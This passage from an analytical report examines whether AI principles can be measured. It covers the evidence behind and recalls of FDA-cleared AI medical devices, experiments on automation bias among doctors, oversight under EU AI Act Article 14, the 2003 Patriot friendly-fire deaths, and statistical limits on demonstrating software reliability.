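The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its method supports. A manufacturer may have run a trial that FDA's page does not link to, or tested its device privately. The team did not search systematically for unregistered studies and could not open every summary. It also had no comparison group of non-AI devices, so the figures don't show that AI devices have less evidence than other FDA-cleared devices. Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard for some of this software. For example, a program that sharpens an image may affect survival too indirectly for any affordable trial to detect.

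Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in three phases: tests on varied past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a later trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. They defend the figure of 500 partly by noting that most existing trials are smaller, which is a poor reason. Even 2,000 may be too few. A trial of that size, divided into two equal groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, and few diagnostic programs are likely to reduce deaths that much. But the proposal specifies a measure, a minimum and when the regulator would check, all of which the ten principles omit.

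### Recalls

When a medical device is recalled, the manufacturer has to correct it or take it off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those cleared devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. However, recalled devices had three events each on average, and some had many more, so a few products could have a large effect on these percentages.

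The team also classified each device by the validation its public summary reported. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall of those from private companies.

When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked the US health department about the study, a spokesperson said it was "not able to confirm" the numbers. That is odd, because Lee's team took them from the government's own database. The spokesperson did not identify any error.

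*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea by measuring how long devices stayed on the market before a recall. It followed 903 devices to the end of August 2024, and companies had recalled 43 of them by then. It reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

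| Characteristic of the device | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on clinical studies missing | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 | Yes |
| Flagged by CORE-MD, a tool for finding reports of device problems | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 | No, barely |
| Flagged both by CORE-MD and in FDA's database of problem reports | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 | Yes |
| Reports of incorrect use | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 | Yes |
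| Reports of temperature problems | 0.45 | 0.03–1.26 | Yes |
| Reports of labelling problems | 0.55 | 0.06–1.37 | Yes |

Ren and colleagues conclude that missing clinical information "was associated with a higher chance of recall". The evidence is weaker than that sentence suggests, because their interval runs from a 16% lower recall rate to a rate 3.5 times as high. The only interval that excludes no effect is for devices that already had reported problems, and it is unsurprising that companies recall those more often.

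The two studies' results are compatible, since their intervals overlap widely. The statistical model that Ren and colleagues used pulls weak associations towards zero, which may explain part of the gap between 1.39 and 2.8. But the studies draw on largely the same devices and recalls, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither study shows that better validation would have prevented a recall. Large listed companies may sell devices to more hospitals, where more people can discover a fault, and Lee's team did not adjust for how widely each device was used. Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. A device with "no reported validation" may have been validated even though its summary didn't mention it.

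Recalls are also an incomplete record of harm, because somebody has to notice the error first. With screening mammograms, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software has found a cancer or raised a false alarm. Recalls don't enforce transparency either, because they are made for faults in a device. A company can leave most of the 17 categories out of its summary without having to recall anything.

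### What FDA sees and the public does not

The strongest objection to these audits is that they measure what was published, not the evidence FDA examined, which is what protects patients. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when FDA added 211 devices to its list in July 2025, it left out most of the information in the applications. A device with an ACTR score of 3 could therefore have undergone thorough tests that were never made public.

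FDA gave some support to this view in April 2026, when it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology software maker, to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency looked back over several years of clearances for one category of detection software. It had put every application on hold before clearing it, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

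At least for that category, FDA does examine performance tests and demand better ones. This is the agency's own account, in a letter defending its powers, but it is specific and suggests that 510(k) clearance is more than a formality. It also strengthens the case for publishing more. If experienced companies routinely submit inadequate tests, hospitals have good reason to ask what the problems were and how the companies fixed them.

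The ninth principle concerns what users receive, and a hospital may get a manual or a sales briefing with far more detail than the public summary. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a manufacturer broke the principle, but much better evidence that a doctor, patient or researcher cannot compare products without the manufacturers' help. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight.

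### Why outsiders could check at all

All of these studies depended on FDA's public list, which had about 1,450 entries by June 2026. Because researchers knew the total number of devices, they could report the share that disclosed a given fact instead of collecting examples. A device's stated intended use also gave them a definite task to test. For example, the output of software for finding lesions on mammograms can be compared with biopsy results. Researchers could use the recall database as an existing record of failures, and companies have a reason to submit evidence because FDA can refuse clearance.

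The law does not count software for the administrative support of a health care facility as a medical device, so an algorithm that allocates places on a care programme may never appear on the list. It also exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 FDA issued new guidance on which advisory software counts as a device. One specialist told Carey (*LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*) that it reversed the agency's 2022 position on two uses. The Congressional Research Service describes FDA's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases.

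Changes to a model after clearance create another difficulty, as they did for the monitor of Upstart's lending model. Since 2022 American law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will assess them. If FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the agency's final advice on such plans for AI. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one.

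FDA has also not finished its guidance on the data and documents that makers of AI devices should submit. It published a draft in January 2025 and put the final version on the lower-priority list in its fiscal 2026 agenda. Congress has ordered the agency to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them.

Generative AI makes intended use harder to define. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device, though in March it had granted breakthrough status, which speeds up development and review, to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. In August, FDA published a discussion paper on how to test such devices before they reach patients and monitor them afterwards, with comments open until October 19 (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes no rules (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device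 Oversight*, 2026). Manufacturers may build these products on general-purpose models that another company controls, so they may be unable to disclose what data went into them. A chatbot that answers any medical question also has no single task whose output can be checked against a biopsy result. Some people would therefore regulate such software more like a health care provider than a device.

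## Doctors checking AI: experiments on human oversight

Companies and regulators often answer doubts about medical AI by promising that a doctor will check its output. Under the World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy, "the final decision should remain with humans", according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). Researchers can test how well doctors check AI by giving them advice known to be wrong and counting how often they reject it. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

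### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious an image looks. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

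| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column directly measures oversight. On average, a very experienced radiologist gave the right category for five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and an inexperienced one for two or three. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but had only five members. The radiologists did not also read the same images without AI suggestions, so some of their mistakes may have had other causes.

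Software can also mislead doctors by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. With prompts, they also looked at these cases less closely, according to eye-tracking results reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

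### Explanations, warnings and training

Regulatory guidance has suggested that doctors would catch more errors if AI systems explained their output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

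Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). With effects of that size, biased advice on about one case in five would cancel out the benefit of ordinary advice on the rest.

About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased model, these parts had nothing to do with the illness. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the model. With explanations, the loss was still 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point improvement could easily be due to chance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that showing physicians a language model's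 reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers on them, though the study's estimates are very imprecise.

Another approach is for the system to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and similar cases. When the system withheld a prediction, it displayed a message saying it was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover the conditions where the system's advice was wrong, plus a few where the researchers withheld correct advice to imitate an imperfect filter.

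| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated patients who did not need it | Failed to treat patients who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's advice | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice stopped the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of advice about a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. The result is also optimistic because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

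Training has not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much worse physicians would have done without the course. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

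### Where doctors caught the errors

Experienced doctors sometimes resist bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. The AI had marked some harmless features as possible aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false markings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

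A much larger study comes from British breast screening, where two people read each mammogram and others arbitrate if they disagree. Some centres arbitrate every proposal to recall a woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI in the past records of 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases.

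Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had proposed recalling about 5,300 women who did not have cancer. The arbitrators reduced this to about 1,400, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly recalled. In 80 of these women, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. The arbitrators had good reason to reject some of the AI's recalls, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer.

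The arbitrators were therefore good at rejecting false alarms but poor at recognising when the AI had found a cancer they could not see themselves. Overall, the arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers and took an estimated 40% less reading time. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women used AI in actual screening. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no increase in cancers appearing between screening rounds. This is good evidence that doctors and AI can work well together, though it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught.

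*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Sixty-seven of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, which suggests that clinicians kept out 42%. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events were attributed to the system. Clinicians can evidently miss many bad recommendations without causing harm that a trial of that size would detect.

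### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Most of these experiments differ from ordinary practice in ways that could change the results. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, where long runs of correct output encourage trust. But they may also have taken less care, because nobody's health depended on their answers. The experiment cannot show which of these opposing effects was stronger.

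Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent.

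Test sets also contain far more disease than a clinic sees. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how this affects radiologists, using a set in which half the women had cancer. The laboratory studies are reliable enough to show that automation bias exists and that some remedies don't remove it, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many errors the staff of a particular hospital will catch.

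### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include AI used for diagnosis, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article lists what an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these abilities are much easier to test than others.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How a test could show a failure |
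|---|---|
| Stop the system safely | Press the stop control and see whether the system halts safely |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Try to do so in the normal software |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask users what sample outputs mean (needs a pass mark) |
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Plant faults and count how many users find (needs a pass mark) |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Hard to fail, since a warning in the training material might be enough |

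Once these duties apply, an inspector could fail a device for lacking a working stop control. It would be much harder to fail one because its users catch only a fifth of its errors, since Article 14 concerns what the design enables people to do and sets no required success rate. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no numerical standard either. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need competence and independent judgment, and that merely being present is not enough.

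The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, makers of AI medical devices do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

For some tasks, doctors no longer know better than AI, although oversight is usually justified on the assumption that they do. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency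 cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to doctors. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that the physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the study was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, the 47-point gap is large enough that a generalist who overruled the system at every disagreement would usually make the diagnosis worse.

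A little algebra shows when overrides help. Suppose the system is right in a share *s* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, and replaces a share *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)c

This exceeds the system's own accuracy, *s*, only if

c/f > s/(1 − s)

If an AI system is right 83% of the time, a doctor can raise its accuracy only by correcting its wrong answers at more than about 4.9 times the rate at which they overturn its right ones. A doctor who corrects 20% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct diagnoses lowers accuracy from 83% to 82.3%. If the same doctor overturns only 2% of the correct diagnoses, accuracy rises to 84.7%. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99.

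Doctors can also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez describes, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, but poor prompting may be part of the reason.

The formula weights all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. A doctor who is less accurate than the system overall may still correct its most dangerous errors, particularly if the doctor can examine the patient and the system has only the notes. It makes sense to concentrate oversight on errors that a doctor can recognise without repeating the whole diagnosis, such as a result from the wrong patient's file or a treatment to which the patient is allergic. Even when the diagnosis is accurate,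 doctors have to find out what the patient wants.

Some AI failures can be found only by auditing many patients' records, however skilled the individual doctor. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had received those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall accuracy.

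### A pass mark for catching errors

A measurable oversight principle would require clinicians with a normal workload to correct at least a stated share of the errors that testers plant in the system's output. It would also have to limit how much correct output they overturn, because otherwise a doctor could pass by rejecting everything.

The planted errors should be ones that competent doctors nearly always find unaided. The British readers in the eye-tracking study found only 71% of the missed cancers without AI, so requiring them to find 90% with it would be unreasonable. Testers must also decide what counts as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a response only if the doctor's answer matches the AI's wrong one, which excludes unrelated mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which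 counts only cases where a doctor first answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This isolates the effect of the advice better, but doctors have to record an answer before they see the AI's.

Normal workload matters in such tests because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. A test in a quiet room would probably overstate how many errors doctors catch in a busy clinic, as would a similar test of air-defence crews or officers approving targets.

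If the pass mark is 80%, a team that catches at least 28 of 30 planted errors has shown with 95% confidence that its true catch rate is above that, provided the errors are independent and typical. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who caught 45.5% of errors, would almost certainly fail. Keeping errors as rare as they are in practice is difficult. If testers plant one error per hundred cases, 30 errors require 3,000 cases, which is practical for a department but slow for a single doctor. Someone must also intercept each planted error before it affects a patient's treatment.

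British breast screening already has a test that could be adapted to measure how well readers check AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes PERFORMS, a compulsory quality-assurance test in which readers interpret mammograms from 60 patients. The organisers could add AI output to these sets and make some of it wrong, to see whether readers catch the errors. Repeating the test would also show whether doctors' skills decline as they come to rely on AI. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, though this before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

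Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that hospitals monitor how often staff agree with wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long they take to verify its output. Each hospital would set its own thresholds in advance and, after a failure, would redesign the workflow or restrict the system's use and then test again. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated these controls. If staff catch too few errors, they treat this as a fault in the whole arrangement, including the software and the staffing, which is sensible given how often trained and experienced doctors fail these tests.

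## Reliability in air defence: the Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Engineers measured reliability long before it appeared in lists of AI principles. They define it as the probability that a system will do a particular job, for a given time, under given conditions. The Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shows why those details matter. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

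The Patriot's software classified each object using criteria that engineers had programmed, without machine learning. But it raised a problem that newer systems share, because a few soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to trust its classification.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

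In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when, as the Tornado began its descent, they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence.

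The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

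The crew had followed their rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, and an air defence system has to allow for that.

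After this incident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot operators saw a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

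A second battery then also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quoted Central Command's finding that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. If interference between the radars caused both tracks, the second report added very little evidence of a real missile.

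Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The Washington Post reported Central Command's version, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the interceptor searched for the non-existent missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

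### What the investigators wanted changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is secret, but a short public summary describes three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed "very poorly". Air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

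At that ratio, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. If it mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms over 41,000 flights. Even if it also detected all nine real missiles, 82% of its alarms would be false.

Testers had already found some of these faults. IFF had failed in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had exposed the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither removed the risk nor covered it in operators' training. The Patriot had therefore failed a test, and the Army used it anyway. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which soldiers tried the software only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. Hawley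 is more pessimistic and regards such accidents as inevitable in systems this complex. The ghost tracks fit that view fairly well, but the Tornado's misclassification does not, because people knew about the risk and could have reduced it.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. That would help only if operators could recognise a false track in time, and in the experiments on doctors, people often accepted a machine's mistakes. Hawley doubts that anyone can watch a nearly autonomous system for hours and then intervene correctly within a minute. The Air Force went further after the second shoot-down and barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the rule would have left troops exposed if Iraq had launched more.

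Friendly fire has continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that officials called the incident preventable. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) did not name the weapon or the cause.

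### What "reliable" has to specify

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success", and the evidence from nine engagements supports that. Whether the system also reliably spared friendly aircraft depends on the denominator used to turn the two shoot-downs into a rate.

| Counted against | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 2, or 18% |
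| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible encounters between a flight and a battery | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row multiplies the flights by the roughly 60 batteries, which assumes that each battery could have observed each flight once. The true figure is unknown, though the Defense Science Board also put it "in the millions" and pointed out that with so many encounters even a very unlikely error could kill someone. *Machine Failing* gives a worse ratio of three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but one of the three was an American F-16's attack on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The Patriot did not fire, and nobody was hurt.

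A manufacturer could truthfully quote the last row, and a pilot's family could truthfully quote the first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe different reliability measures for different jobs. A system that acts only in an emergency needs a low probability of failure on demand, while one that continuously controls something dangerous needs a low rate of failures per hour. Patriot needs both, because it must hit a missile when one arrives and must not fire at anything else the rest of the time. Making it quicker to fire lowers the probability of failure on demand but raises the rate of failures per hour, so a requirement that covers only one of them is easy to meet and nearly useless.

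A reliability figure also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. For Patriot, these would include the operating mode, the number of radars nearby, the density of friendly traffic and the share of aircraft with broken transponders. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues more generally that a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

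### The rule of three

The reasoning that led to 300 million failure-free hours for a safety-critical system also works for separate trials. If the probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5%, as before, gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

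p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million to show that the rate is below one in a million.

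Three million trials is more than all the encounters in the table. Even a rate of one in a million would have been too high, since it gives a 91% chance of at least one wrongful shoot-down across 2.5 million encounters. To cut that chance to 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 48 million. Proving that rate would take about 144 million clean trials, 58 times the number of encounters in the war.

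Peacetime exercises are far smaller. A thousand encounters without an error would show only that the error rate was below 0.3%, which would still allow more than 7,000 errors in a war of this size. The rule is less exact when *n* is small, but under the full equation, nine successful interceptions out of nine are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and the Patriot cases violated both assumptions. Repeated tests of a single battery could not have revealed a fault caused by two radars interfering with each other. Likewise, even a million exercises with working transponders would have provided little evidence about cases like the Tornado's.

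### Failure targets in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries decide how much harm they will accept from the whole system, then derive a numerical limit for each part. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours. If one system on each aircraft failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. The requirement as they quote it excludes software faults, and they object that software should also have a numerical target, since everything around it has one.

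A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the appropriate measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand. This can be much easier to test. If the target were one failure in 10,000 demands, testers would need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which would take a little over 100 days at five minutes each.

No such programme is possible for the airliner. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Experience in service also accumulates too slowly. The fleet in the previous example would fly about 100 million hours in 30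 years. If it had no failures in that time, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a limit 30 times the target.

Testers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but reliability grows slowly this way. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Testers find and fix the frequent bugs first, and each remaining bug may appear only once in thousands of years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one.

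These calculations date from the early 1990s, but faster computers do not change the arithmetic behind them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

### What fills the gap

Engineers therefore add other kinds of evidence, starting with the design. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping the number of interacting parts low enough for analysts to model how they fail. A design can also rule out certain errors, however the software classifies a target. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors for coalition aircraft. If batteries had held their fire inside one, it could have protected the Tornado despite its dead transponder. But an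 enemy who discovers a corridor can use it too.

Redundancy means having spare components that take over when one fails. If two components fail independently, each once in 100,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight only once in ten billion. Redundancy works well against worn-out hardware but is much less reliable against software mistakes, because separate teams of programmers may misunderstand the same requirement. Butler and Finelli find neither experiments nor arguments strong enough to justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The two batteries near Karbala illustrate the danger, since both produced the same wrong result.

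In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and trace the combinations of faults that could cause each one. For Patriot, one sequence would be that a transponder fails without warning the crew, the aircraft sends no IFF codes, and its descent looks like an attack. Each step suggests a remedy. For example, the British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of transponder failure. Hazard analysis would have helped more here than a mathematical proof that the software followed its specification, because the Patriot correctly applied criteria that were too broad.

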